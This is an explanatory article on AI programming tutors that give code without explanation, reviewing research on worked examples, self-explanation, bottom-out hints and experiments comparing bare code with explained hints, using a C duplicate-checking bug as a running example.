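# Code-only answers from AI tutors, and students who game the system instead of learning

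## What is a code-only answer from an AI tutor?

A code-only answer is a working solution, or a corrected version of the student's program, that an AI tutor gives without any explanation. An AI tutor is a language model (a program that generates text, including code, in reply to written requests) that students use for help with coursework. Some AI tutors belong to a particular course, and others are general chatbots such as ChatGPT. A beginner can submit a code-only answer and pass the exercise without learning why the program works. Teachers also fear that students will gradually come to use the tutor only to get past the next exercise. Researchers who study older teaching software call this behaviour "gaming the system", which means exploiting how the software responds to get answers and advance without thinking about the material.

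### Exercises, tests and helpers

Beginners learn programming mostly by writing short programs. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser, 2026) describes a Python course in which first-year business students in Austria complete eight graded assignments of five tasks each. Moodle, the university's online learning platform, runs every submission on prepared test cases and marks the code right or wrong. Automatic tests like these cannot check who wrote a program or whether that person could write it again.

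Many courses also employ teaching assistants (TAs), often older students, to help in person. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants* (Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) studied a C programming course with 1,034 students, who had a week for each set of exercises and could work online or visit an optional lab with a human TA. *Desirable Characteristics for AI Teaching Assistants in Programming Education* (Denny, MacNeil and colleagues, 2024) points out that TAs keep fixed hours, and that some students hesitate to ask them anything while others take up most of their time. An AI tutor is available all night and costs little. In the course that paper studied, students sent an AI tutor 6,051 queries over 13 days for US$510, roughly the cost of 30 hours of a TA's time. AI tutors for courses often have guardrails, which are instructions or design features that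 keep the tutor from handing over the solution. The Austrian tutor, for instance, offers hints and questions, and its designers instructed it not to produce complete solutions.

### One bug and four kinds of help

One of the exercises that Kapoor and colleagues set was to repair a short function named isRepeated. It takes an array, which is a numbered list of values, and should return 1 if any value occurs more than once and 0 otherwise. In C, a version with their bug looks like this:

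```c
int isRepeated(int values[], int length)
{
    int i, j;
    for (i = 0; i < length; i++) {
        for (j = i; j < length; j++) {
            if (values[i] == values[j]) {
                return 1;
            }
        }
    }
    return 0;
}
```

The two loops go through pairs of positions, i and j, and compare the values there. C counts positions from 0, and on the first pass i and j are both 0. Given the array 4, 7, 9, the function therefore compares the 4 with itself, finds a match and returns 1, even though nothing repeats. It returns 1 for every other non-empty array too. A test with 3, 5, 3 would not reveal the bug, because 1 is the right result there, but a test with no repeats, such as 4, 7, 9, would. Starting the inner loop at i + 1 fixes the bug, because each element is then compared only with the elements after it.

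A student stuck on this exercise could get several forms of help. The table orders them by how much work each leaves the student to do before the exercise passes.

| Kind of help | What the student might receive | What the student still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | "Which two elements does the function compare first?" | Find the cause, work out a repair, write it |
| Explanation | "The inner loop starts at i, so every element meets itself and counts as a repeat." | Work out the repair and write it |
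| Code with explanation | `for (j = i + 1; j < length; j++)`, with the sentence "Starting at i + 1 compares each element only with later ones." | Read the reason and see that it holds |
| Code alone | `for (j = i + 1; j < length; j++)` | Paste it in |

For understanding, the order of the last two rows reverses. A student who gets only code is left to work out why the new line is right, which psychologists call self-explanation, and the exercise doesn't require it.

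Replies do not always fit one row. Denny and colleagues had used the same exercise a year earlier with CodeHelp, a tutor whose instructions forbid it to write code and whose software checks each reply for code before the student gets it. One query consisted of the faulty function and the words "it contains a bug". The reply explained that the loop compares each element with itself, then advised starting the inner loop from i + 1 instead of i. It contained no corrected program but described the entire fix in words. When a fix is three characters long, an explanation can reveal as much as code does. The guardrail had more effect on a longer exercise, a function that tests whether a number is prime, because CodeHelp returned a list of steps in prose that students still had to turn into C.

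Kapoor and colleagues gave their tutor a guardrail too, but added a "See Solution" button that switched it off. The button prompted the model for both correct code and a detailed explanation, so students who pressed it did not get a code-only answer. Few studies of AI tutors isolate the code-only answer, so a finding about students who "had access to ChatGPT" is about a mixture of code and text.

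### Hint sequences and the bottom-out hint

Teaching software gave out answers long before language models did. Many older tutoring systems arranged their help as a hint sequence. *Hint sequence*, a reference page from LearnLab, a learning-science centre in Pittsburgh, describes how this works. A student who asks for help first gets a general hint. Clicking "Explain more" brings up a more specific one, and the student can continue until the last hint, called the bottom-out hint.

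VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* gives an example from Andes, a physics tutor, in which an elevator slows down as it descends. The first hint tells the student to notice that the elevator is slowing down. The next gives the general rule that a slowing object accelerates in the direction opposite to its velocity. Another applies the rule to the elevator, which is moving downward and so must be accelerating upward. The final hint, called the bottom-out hint, is "Draw the acceleration vector straight up." It is correct, and the student can act on it at once, but it contains none of the physics.

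That makes the bottom-out hint the closest precursor of the code-only answer, although it gives only one step and an AI tutor can produce a whole program. Unlike a code-only answer, a bottom-out hint also comes after hints that give the reasons, so a student who reaches it has at least had them on the screen, though perhaps not for long. VanLehn describes students who click rapidly through to the last hint, and designers who responded by delaying its appearance. LearnLab's *Help abuse* classifies this clicking as a form of gaming the system.

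Language models can also generate hint sequences. Xiao, Hou and Stamper (2024), in *Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices*, built a system that returns four levels of help for each request. The most general level indicates where to focus, and the next describes in a sentence or two what to do. The third is a worked example, which gives the full code for a similar step in a different setting. For isRepeated, that might be a loop that lists the matches in a chess tournament, where nobody plays against himself. The last level, the bottom-out hint, is the exact code for the student's next step, seven lines on average, with explanatory comments. Even this hint is not a code-only answer, because it covers only one step and includes some explanation.

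### How code arrives without its reasons

Some tools leave out the explanation by design. Xiao and colleagues describe iSnap, a tutoring system that predates current chatbots and shows the student's faulty code beside a suggested next version. Developers can also make an AI tutor leave out explanations by instructing the model to return only the repaired program.

In other cases, the student asks for code. *Unpacking Vibe Coding* (Rinja, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) classified the messages that 110 students in an American undergraduate course on artificial intelligence exchanged with a course chatbot. Of 9,709 student messages, 5,504 delegated a task, meaning that the student pasted in the assignment, some code or some output, or told the chatbot to do something, without asking a question. Some of this was not evasion, since parts of the assignments told students to use the chatbot. Delegating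 also did not necessarily produce a bare answer. The chatbot gave a ready-to-use solution in 5,192 replies and an explanation in 6,722. That leaves 2,987 replies without an explanation, so at most 31% of all replies gave an unexplained solution, and some of those solutions would not have been code.

Finally, a student can receive an explanation but not read it, which can have the same effect as a code-only answer. One participant in the study by Xiao and colleagues received a worked example that included the line `gender = row[0]`, with a comment warning that it assumed gender was in the first column of the data. The student copied the line without noticing the comment, and the program read the wrong column. An experiment that compares code alone with code plus an explanation therefore has to check whether students read the explanation.

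### Instrumental and executive help-seeking

Nelson-Le Gall (1985), in *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning*, a review of research on schoolchildren, separated executive from instrumental help-seeking. A student seeking executive help wants someone else to solve the problem and cares about the finished product. A student seeking instrumental help wants to learn how to solve it and asks only for as much help as that takes. For isRepeated, "Fix this function" is an executive request, and "Why does this return 1 when no value repeats?" is an instrumental one. Computing educators still use this distinction, sometimes under the names expedient and adaptive, as in *Self-Reported AI Usage for Learning in Computer Science Education* (2026).

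Nelson-Le Gall wrote that some problems call for executive requests, and that the harm comes from continuing to rely on more help than one needs. She also expected a skilled learner to refuse help with a task they could do alone.

Her distinction concerns intentions, which a log of messages does not record. Rinja and colleagues infer them from the wording, counting questions as instrumental and delegated tasks and pasted error messages as executive. This misclassifies a student who pastes an error message because she wants to understand it. The kind of help a student seeks can also differ from the kind of reply she gets. Some of Kapoor's students asked for the solution to check their own finished work, and CodeHelp, whose designers kept code out of its replies, answered even executive requests with an explanation.

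### Passing the exercise and learning from it

Once a student has pasted in the corrected loop, isRepeated passes its tests, but that doesn't show whether the student has learned anything. Finding out takes an unaided test, a later task or exam that the student does without the tutor. A good unaided task for this exercise would be to write a function that reports whether two different arrays have a value in common. Its inner loop has to start at 0, because elements at the same position belong to different arrays and must be compared. A student who understood why isRepeated needed i + 1 can see this, while one who memorised "start at i + 1" will write a function that misses matches.

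The distinction between learning and performance is much older than AI. *Learning versus performance* (2015), a review of research on motor skills and verbal memory, defines learning as a relatively permanent change in understanding or skill, and concludes that performance during practice is often an unreliable sign of it. People can learn without visibly improving, and their performance can improve when they have learned little. They also tend to take smooth practice as evidence that they will remember. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to AI tools.

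In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) had 59 beginning computing students complete three short C functions, some with ChatGPT and the others with ordinary web search. They analysed the results of 55. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the automatic tests and the search group 69%. Everyone then answered ten written questions about the tasks without seeing their code. The ChatGPT group scored lower on this quiz, 41% against 53%, and again when it was repeated 48 hours later, 39% against 52%. Students were assigned to groups at random, with an adjustment to balance the sexes, so the groups should not differ systematically in anything other than the kind of help they got that could explain the result.

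The study is limited as evidence about code-only answers because ChatGPT could explain as well as write code, and it was compared with web search. Some quiz questions were also about details of the submitted solutions, which people who wrote their own code would remember better, and nobody had to write a new program unaided.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which students who had access to AI while studying academic material did better on unaided tests than students without it, both immediately afterwards and a week later, although both groups had spent the same amount of time. An AI tool that helps students study can evidently raise both performance and learning, so the results of Bergh and colleagues don't prove that AI help in general lowers learning.

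Many studies of AI tutors report only correlations, which cannot by themselves show cause. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025), for example, found that pupils who sent a chatbot more requests, especially executive ones (requests for solutions), did worse on the midterm exam. Relying on the chatbot may have held them back, but it is equally possible that students with low prior knowledge or low marks asked for more solutions because they were already stuck. Kapoor and colleagues raise the same doubt about the lower exam marks of students who pressed "See Solution" on every exercise.

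Researchers compare results across studies with different exams using an effect size (d), which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely marks spread around their average. If one group averages 66 on an exam, another averages 60, and the standard deviation is 15, then d is 0.4. If the marks follow a bell curve, the average student in the higher-scoring group would outscore about 66% of the other group.

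## Why might finished code teach a struggling student little?

Psychologists have repeatedly found that beginners learn more from worked examples, which are problems shown with their full solutions, than from solving the same problems unaided. If a program from an AI tutor serves as a worked example, a student could learn something even from a code-only answer.

### What worked examples do for beginners

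In the original experiments, published in 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper had school students practise rearranging algebraic equations, such as solving c(a + b) = f for a. Some solved every equation themselves. Others got the equations in pairs of the same form, and studied a written solution to one before solving the other. The students with worked examples needed far less time to practise. Afterwards they solved new equations of that form faster and with fewer mistakes, but they did no better on equations with a different structure.

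Sweller's explanation, which he developed into cognitive load theory, starts from the fact that people can hold and combine only a few items in working memory at once. A beginner solving c(a + b) = f for a compares the equation with the goal, looks for a move that would bring the two closer, tries it and keeps track of the result. This search may produce the right answer but leave no attention for noticing what kind of equation it was. A worked example removes the search, so the student can study the moves (divide by c, then subtract b) and remember the pattern.

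A similar argument supports giving the answer to a programming student who is stuck. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Programming Hints* (Marwan, Williams and Price, 2019) cites the psychologist John Anderson's theory of skill learning, according to which an unsuccessful search for an answer is unlikely to teach anything. On that view, a student who has spent an hour getting nowhere loses little by seeing the solution.

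A code-only answer differs from Sweller and Cooper's examples, though. Their students studied one solution and then had to solve a matching problem, whereas a student who receives the code for the exercise itself has nothing left to solve. The algebra examples also showed every step in order, while finished code omits the test that revealed the bug and the reasoning that located it.

### Students who explain the steps to themselves

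Even a textbook's worked examples leave out reasons. *Self-Explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989) discusses one in which a block hangs from a knot where three strings meet. The solution treats the knot as the body on which the forces act but does not explain why. All three strings pull on the knot, and the knot is at rest, so the pulls must cancel, which gives the equations. A student who misses this will not know what to treat as the body in the next problem.

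To see how students cope with such gaps, Chi and colleagues had eight people who had never taken university physics study mechanics from a textbook for 8 to 29 hours over several weeks. The students had to answer questions about the main chapter correctly before they reached its worked examples. They then talked aloud while studying three examples, and later worked through 19 problems without feedback. The researchers divided them into better and weaker solvers by their scores on those problems. The table gives the average for each group.

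| | Four better solvers | Four weaker solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 12 problems much like the examples | 96% | 62% |
| Score on 7 problems from the end of the chapter | 68% | 30% |
| Minutes spent on each example | 13 | 7.4 |
| Explanations of the physics, per example | 15.9 | 4.3 |
| Remarks that something was unclear, per example | 9.3 | 1.1 |

Nearly all of the better solvers' explanations justified a step, for instance by giving its purpose or the conditions under which it applies. About a third of the weaker solvers' explanations only put the diagram into words. When the weaker solvers later got stuck on a problem, they reread the example from its first line until they found an equation to copy, while the better solvers usually looked up a single line.

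The weaker solvers were struggling, judging by their marks, but they had learned as much from the text as the better solvers. Chi and colleagues divided Newton's three laws into 12 components and counted how many each student could state before seeing the examples. Both groups averaged 5.5. While explaining the examples, the better solvers added three more on average, and the weaker solvers added almost none.

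The study had only eight participants, and the researchers grouped them by the results they wanted to explain. It therefore shows that students who solve more problems also explain more, but not that explaining caused their success. The better solvers also spent nearly twice as long on each example. A 1994 study by Chi and other colleagues provides better causal evidence. Eighth-graders who were asked to explain each sentence of a biology text to themselves gained more than others who read the text twice.

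It is still unclear whether students benefit from producing an explanation or from having one. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* points out that the early research compared students who explained with students who had no explanation. Its preliminary results favoured explanations that students produced themselves over ones they were given. Either way, a code-only answer is unlikely to help the students Chi and colleagues called "poor", because it contains no explanation and such students seldom produce their own.

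The same pattern appears in programming. Chi and colleagues cite work by Peter Pirolli and John Anderson, who watched 19 novices learn to write functions that call themselves. All but one worked by analogy with an example, and their success depended on how well they understood why the example worked.

### Bottom-out hints as worked examples

Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger studied for years how pupils use help in a geometry tutor. They concluded that a bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, teaches only pupils who explain it to themselves, and that pupils rarely do this unprompted. Marwan and colleagues apply this to programming, where many automatic hints give an edit without a reason for it.

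However, Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) argued in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples* against treating every student who clicks through to the last hint as a cheat, since some may be looking for a worked example. They looked for signs of thinking in the geometry tutor's logs, which recorded the time of every action by 39 students.

A log records the time between two clicks but not what the student did during it. Shih and colleagues give the example of a student who opens a hint and enters the answer about 15 seconds later. The student spends only three of those seconds on the hint, two looking at the clock, nine thinking about a date, and the rest typing. After entering the answer, the student reflects on it for two more seconds, which the log counts towards the next step.

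The researchers estimated thinking time by taking the student's median time between receiving a bottom-out hint and entering the correct answer, then subtracting typing time, which they estimated from the student's fastest answer. Using the median kept occasional long daydreams from distorting the result. They estimated reflection time as how much longer the student took on the step following one with a bottom-out hint than on the step following one solved without such a hint. The student's hint time was the sum of thinking time and reflection time.

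Among the 18 students who used the ordinary tutor and had enough hints to analyse, hint time correlated at 0.48 with learning gain from pretest to post-test. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 a perfect one.) Total working time correlated with gain at only 0.23. In a second version of the tutor, where 19 students had to name the theorem behind each correct answer, hint time and gain correlated at 0.41.

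So some students evidently learned from bottom-out hints, and they tended to be the ones who paused over them. But with 18 students, a correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.77. Nobody assigned students to think longer, so the more able ones may simply have paused more. Shih and colleagues found almost no correlation between hint time and pretest scores, which counts against this explanation. However, the pretest was so hard that most scores were near the bottom, so it may not have distinguished strong students from weak ones. Their hints also gave the answer to one step of a geometry problem, and a student has much more to explain in a whole program.

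### What a student must infer from "j = i + 1"

A student may have to work out a lot to understand even one corrected line. In the isRepeated exercise, the inner loop wrongly starts at i. Suppose a student receives only the corrected line, `for (j = i + 1; j < length; j++)`. The table lists what she would have to work out to understand it, and whether she would learn each point from a one-line explanation, "Starting at i + 1 compares each element only with later ones".

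| What she must work out | What she needs to know | Does the one-line explanation supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The old loop compared each element with itself | How one loop runs inside another, and that i is a position while values[i] is the value stored there | By implication |
| A single false match gives the wrong result | That `return` ends the whole function, loops included | No |
| The new loop misses no pair | That earlier passes have already compared the earlier elements | No |
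| The last pass is safe, although j starts beyond the end of the array | That a `for` loop checks its condition before it runs | No |
| Where else i + 1 would be right | That the aim is to compare every pair within one array | Partly |

An experienced programmer works all this out in a few seconds by tracing a case. With the array 4, 7, 9, the first pass compares 4 with 7 and with 9, and the second compares 7 with 9. On the third, j starts at 3, so the condition fails and the loop does nothing. The function has compared all three pairs without finding a match, so it reaches `return 0`.

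Many beginners cannot trace like this. Mayr (2026), in *Knowledge Markers*, cites a 2004 multinational study in which Raymond Lister and colleagues found that many students had trouble reading and tracing even short programs. A student who cannot trace the loops cannot get past the first row of the table, however long she looks at the corrected line, and telling her to think harder would not help much.

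She could still take away a rule, but probably the wrong one. Marwan and colleagues warn that students who learn steps without principles pick up rules that are too specific, such as "a for-loop counter always starts at 0". After isRepeated, the rule might be "the inner loop starts at i + 1", which also works for some sorting programs, but for a different reason. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes deliberately adding bugs to AI-written code before showing it to students. One bug made the inner loop of a sort start at the beginning of the range instead of at i + 1. That loop should start at i + 1 because the earlier elements are already in place, and going back to them would disturb their order. In isRepeated, going back to the earlier elements would only waste time, and the loop starts at i + 1 to avoid comparing an element with itself.

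The corrected line does not show which of these reasons applies. In a Python version of the exercise in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), a model started both loops at 0. A person told it to start the second loop at i + 1, without saying why, and its next program was right. Starting at 0 and skipping the case where i equals j would also have worked, but the corrected code alone does not show that.

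Even a short explanation can help with this. The CodeHelp reply that Denny and colleagues printed named the self-comparison, explained that the function would report a duplicate even when there were none, and ended with general advice to check where each loop starts and ends. That covers the first two rows of the table and gives the student something to use in another program. It takes experiments to show whether students who get such sentences with their code learn more.

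### How much help is best, and for whom

Tutors have to decide when to give students information and when to withhold it, a general problem that Koedinger and Aleven named the assistance dilemma in 2007. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the dilemma by explaining that too much help prevents productive struggle and too little causes frustration. A student who cannot trace loops may get nowhere with the hint "Which two elements does the function compare first?", but giving her the finished line leaves her no reason to learn to trace them.

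The right amount of help also changes as a student learns. In 2001 experiments with trade apprentices, Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues found that inexperienced trainees learned more from worked examples than from solving problems. As the trainees gained experience, the advantage disappeared, and eventually solving problems worked better. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. People who already know the pattern have little use for a detailed solution, and reading it takes up attention they could spend on practice. Pavlik and Koedinger therefore proposed in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula* that software should adjust its help over time for each student and each piece of knowledge. One form of adjustment they cite as already proven beneficial is adaptive fading, in which a tutor replaces worked steps with steps to solve as the student improves.

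Expertise reversal, the finding that worked examples help beginners more than experienced students, may not apply to finished code. Worked examples lay out the steps, while a code-only answer leaves the reader to reconstruct them. The students who can do that are mostly those who could have written the code themselves. If so, bare code gives a beginner too little information to learn from and also leaves nothing to practice. This is an inference from research on other materials, and it could be wrong if beginners learn more from reading code than their difficulty with tracing suggests.

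### Why reading code feels like understanding it

A student who has learned nothing from a corrected loop may not notice, and so may not ask for an explanation. The weaker solvers in the physics study mostly did not notice when they failed to understand. When they commented on their own understanding, they said they understood 85% of the time, compared with 53% for the better solvers. Three of the four better solvers said they were confused by the unexplained line about the knot, but none of the weaker ones did.

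Asher Koriat and Robert Bjork described one cause in 2005. They had people study pairs of words and predict whether they would later recall the second word when shown the first. People were overconfident, especially about pairs that seem closely related only when both words are visible, because they made their predictions while looking at the answer and then had to recall it without seeing it. A student who is given a corrected loop is in the same position. Once "i + 1" is on the screen, it looks obvious, and she doesn't get to test whether she could have written it herself.

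Kobler and colleagues call this the illusion of fluency, and say the weakest students may misjudge themselves most. They cite research by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning in which the lowest-scoring quarter of participants placed themselves, on average, at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high. Some of that gap is a statistical artefact, because people who score near the bottom have little room to underestimate themselves, but there is still no reason to expect struggling students to judge their own learning well.

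Passing an exercise's tests also doesn't show students whether they learned from finished code. In the course that Kapoor and colleagues studied, 865 of the 885 participants passed every test on the isRepeated exercise. They included at least 130 of the 150 who had pressed "See Solution" for that exercise and received code with an explanation.

### Where code alone could be enough

A student who understands nested loops but typed i instead of i + 1 by mistake can recognise the slip from the corrected code, and an explanation would only slow her down. Students can also use code alone to check finished work. In the log data of Kapoor and colleagues, 37 of the 440 students who used "See Solution" had at least one problem where they first pressed it after their own program had passed all the tests.

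Some things in programming have no reason that a beginner needs to work out. In C, `%d` prints a whole number because the designers of the language chose those characters. A student can learn nearly everything about it from a line of code that uses it.

The hardest case is the student who is stuck and would otherwise give up. Code at least lets her continue to the next exercise, and some students study a solution afterwards. One of Kapoor's students reported using it to "work backwards". A finished solution is probably more useful for this when it solves a similar problem and comes with notes. LearnLab's *Ringenberg Examples-as-Help* compares students who could consult annotated worked examples during homework with students who got hint sequences. The students with examples solved fewer problems in less time, and both groups did better than students who did no homework. But the examples came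 with explanations, and students still had to solve their own problems, so the result is weak evidence about bare code for the exercise itself.

A struggling student also has trouble telling which parts of finished code are just notation and which have reasoning behind them. If she cannot trace the loops, `i + 1` looks to her much like the notation `%d`, and she may memorise it without suspecting there is anything to understand.

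## Does adding an explanation to the code improve learning?

*The Impact of Adding Textual Explanations to Next-step Hints* (Marwan, Lytle and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to an experiment comparing bare and explained code. It used iSnap, the tutoring system that shows a student's faulty program beside a suggested next version. Students build iSnap programs by snapping blocks together, and each hint proposes one block to add. The researchers wrote a short text for each hint on where to find the block in the menu, what it does and why the program needs it. In an exercise on drawing a polygon, for instance, one hint showed the "pen down" block, with an explanation that a moving figure leaves a trail when the pen is down, so this block has to come before the drawing.

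### What text adds to a code hint

Marwan, Lytle and colleagues first tried the texts in a programming course for 45 students from other subjects, who got text with their hints on some exercises and code alone on others. On the first lab exercise, students with and without text used the suggested block about equally often. On the homework, students followed 95% of hints with text and 70% of hints without it. On the second lab exercise, they followed 70% and 47%. These percentages come from groups of five to eleven people, because most students never asked for a hint. The researchers did not compare the students' programs, because students could also get help from TAs in the lab and nearly everyone finished the homework correctly.

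They then recruited 88 people with no programming experience through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each had 15 minutes to write a program that draws a polygon with as many sides as the user asks for, and iSnap interrupted them with a hint every two minutes. The hints contained code and text for 48 randomly chosen people and only code for the other 40.

The people with text understood better what the hints were for. After each hint, iSnap showed roughly half the participants a question, such as how they would use the hint. Two researchers rated the 125 replies without knowing which kind of hint the writer had seen. On average, people with text connected the hint to their own program in 52% of their replies, compared with 22% for people with code alone. They connected it to the goal of the exercise in 35% of replies, compared with 12%, and used correct programming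 concepts in 29%, compared with 12%. The last difference just missed statistical significance. The text stayed on the screen while people wrote, so some may only have reworded it, although nobody copied it word for word.

Better explanations did not lead to better programs. The researchers divided each task into four objectives, such as drawing a shape or using the number the user typed in. People who got text with the code completed 2.31 objectives on average, and people who got code alone completed 2.15. On a second task, drawing a strip of triangles, the code-only group completed more, averaging 2.48 objectives to the text group's 2.15. Neither difference was statistically significant. The second task also didn't measure what people could do unaided, because everyone received randomly chosen kinds of hints while working on it.

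A rough calculation from the published averages gives an effect of d = −0.23 for the text on the second task, with a plausible range from −0.65 to 0.19. A large gain is therefore unlikely, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest one.

### Explanations against bare answers in mathematics

Explanations did help in a much larger experiment on school mathematics. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had about 1,200 people, again recruited through Mechanical Turk, practise problems and then answer similar new questions without help. Some saw only the correct answer to each practice problem. Others also got an explanation from OpenAI's language model GPT-4, either in its ordinary form or instructed to act like a human tutor and suggest memorable strategies. The researchers also varied whether people had to attempt a problem before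 seeing the answer.

One type of problem was to find the average speed of a trip with several parts. Suppose a driver goes to a town at 30 miles an hour and returns along the same road at 60. Many people would choose 45, but the correct answer is 40. Someone who sees only "40" learns that 45 was wrong but not how to solve the next problem. The tutor-like explanations included the advice to make up a convenient value for whatever the problem leaves out. If the town is 60 miles away, the drive takes two hours there and one hour back, so the driver covers 120 miles in three hours, or 40 miles an hour.

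People who read explanations did better on the test than people who saw only answers. Kumar and colleagues found the largest benefit among those who had tried the problems first, but explanations also helped people who read them before trying. Explanations may have helped because people reused the strategies in them. EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, a summary by an education company, reports that about half of the people who had read an explanation used its strategy on the test problems. Of those who had seen only answers, 72% guessed or used some other method.

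In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave some people explanations that contained arithmetic errors or ended in the wrong answer. These people learned less than those who saw correct explanations but more than those who saw only correct answers. Presumably a calculation with an arithmetic error still shows which quantities to combine.

Explanations should add less to code than they did to these multiple-choice answers, at least for students who can trace a program, because code already contains the whole method and a multiple-choice answer contains none of it. The lessons were also brief, with two practice problems, a one-minute game, and then two test problems. As The Decoder's *From AI to A+* reports, the researchers did not include a group with ordinary textbook explanations, so the gain may have little to do with the explanations coming from a language model.

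### Which explanation, and how much of it sinks in

*Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (Bernstein, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether some explanations help students more than others. In the study, 971 first-year engineering students read short C programs that use recursion, meaning that a function calls itself. For example, one function sums an array by adding the last element to the result of calling itself on the rest. Students saw three explanations of each program, all written by a language model. In one group, all three came from the same request to explain the code. In the other, the first explained what the function does, the second the concept behind it and the third the goal of the program.

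Students then answered one multiple-choice and one open question about each program. Both groups scored close to 90% or above on the multiple-choice questions. The open questions were harder, and the table shows the share of students who answered them correctly.

| Program | Three similar explanations | Three different explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up an array | 40% | 48% |
| Randomising a string | 58% | 66% |
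| Counting a character | 62% | 70% |

The difference is about eight points each time, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. Everyone got explanations, so the study cannot show what students would have understood from the code alone. It also tested only comprehension, right after the reading, and nobody wrote a program.

The scores still suggest that written explanations can only help so much. The open question on the array program asked students to compare recursion with a loop, and more than half answered it incorrectly even with three different explanations.

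### Making students explain the hint

One way to get students to do more with an explanation is to ask them to write their own. In a follow-up to the iSnap experiment, Marwan and colleagues tested whether this carries over to a task without help. They recruited 250 Mechanical Turk workers and analysed the results of 201, excluding those who had made no attempt, started over or programmed before. The tasks were again the polygon and the strip of triangles, with 15 minutes for each.

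On the polygon task, one group had no hints, a second could open code hints with text, and a third got the same hints followed by a question, such as "Why do you think the system recommended this hint?" The third group had to type at least 20 characters before closing a hint. Nobody had hints on the strip of triangles, so it tested what people could do unaided.

| | No hints | Code and text | Code, text and a question |
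|---|---|---|---|
| People | 63 | 79 | 59 |
| Objectives completed on the polygon, out of 4 | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.80 |
| Finished the whole polygon task | 22.2% | 27.8% | 45.8% |
| Objectives completed on the triangles, out of 4 | 2.09 | 1.90 | 2.47 |
| Finished the two repeated objectives on the triangles | 41.2% | 49.3% | 67.7% |

Both groups with hints completed significantly more of the polygon than the group without hints. On the triangles, the advantage of code and text disappeared, and the overall differences between the three groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

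The researchers then looked separately at the first two objectives of the triangle task, which were the same as in the polygon task. These were to draw something and to repeat an action as many times as the user requests. On these objectives, people who had explained their hints did better than both other groups, while those who had only read the text did not differ significantly from people who had never seen a hint.

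This is the best evidence that students' own explanations matter, but it has several weaknesses. The researchers chose the analysis post hoc, after a comparison of overall scores was inconclusive. Dividing data in several ways will sometimes produce a significant difference by chance. No group received code without text, so the experiment cannot measure what the text contributed. Mechanical Turk workers also have different reasons for finishing a task than students taking a graded course.

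The gain was also narrow. The question made no significant difference on the other two objectives, which required people to use loops in a new way, such as putting one inside another. In terms of the isRepeated exercise, people got better at writing the same loop again, which is easier than seeing that comparing two different arrays needs a different starting point.

It is also uncertain whether explaining was what helped. People who had to answer a question kept each hint open for a median of 27 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for the others. They also opened fewer hints and used a larger share of the blocks that the hints suggested. The extra time alone might account for the gain, since pupils in the geometry study by Shih and colleagues learned more if they paused over the last hint. A fourth group given an empty box and a 27-second timer instead of a question would have helped test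 this.

### Other ways of working on finished code

Students can also do things with generated code besides explaining it. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, compared seven such activities with receiving a solution and a detailed explanation. The 82 participants came from a university data structures course, so they were past the beginner stage. After a pretest, the researchers formed eight groups of similar ability, each with ten or eleven students. Every student solved four problems with AI-generated code and then wrote two similar programs unaided.

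One activity, Lead-and-Reveal, hid the code at first. The student answered a question about what the next step should do, and a correct answer or a third wrong one revealed the corresponding line. For isRepeated, the student might have to say which elements the function should compare with the current one, and the answer would reveal the inner loop. In Trace-and-Predict, the student stepped through the finished code on an example, predicting the values of variables. In a third activity, students put scrambled lines in order. The other four were typing out the code, repairing errors that the AI had inserted, writing code from an outline, and answering questions about finished code before using it.

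The students who received only code and an explanation scored nearly the lowest on the unaided tasks, averaging 31.5. One of them said afterwards, "I wasn't able to apply it." The average was 58.3 after Lead-and-Reveal, and 54.1 after Trace-and-Predict and after the scrambled lines. The gaps are large, but with about ten students per group, none was statistically significant.

Answering questions about finished code, the activity most like the question in iSnap, was not among the three best. Some students complained that the questions covered lines whose purpose was obvious and left them without a view of the whole program.

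The researchers therefore improved the two most promising activities and ran a second study in which 42 students tried both, as well as plain code with an explanation. The earlier advantage disappeared, with students averaging 64.3 after Trace-and-Predict, 57.6 after plain code with an explanation and 55.0 after Lead-and-Reveal. The differences were again not significant. This time the test asked for only three to five missing lines of a program, which may have been too easy to show a difference. It is also quite possible that the large gaps in the first study were partly luck.

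In the second study, students spent about 8 minutes on the plain code, 14 on Lead-and-Reveal and 21 on Trace-and-Predict. The researchers still favour Lead-and-Reveal because students' confidence afterwards agreed better with their scores, with a correlation of 0.26 compared with 0.16 for plain code. A difference that small could easily arise by chance with 42 students.

Neither study included a group that received only code or a group without AI. Kazemitabaar and colleagues mention CodeTailor, a system that gives students a corrected program as scrambled lines to put in order. Its designers found that students learned more this way than by receiving the code directly.

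### Hints that speed up an exercise

Two classroom studies from 2026 gave students explanations in words and measured only whether, or how fast, they solved the exercise. The results therefore don't show whether the students learned more.

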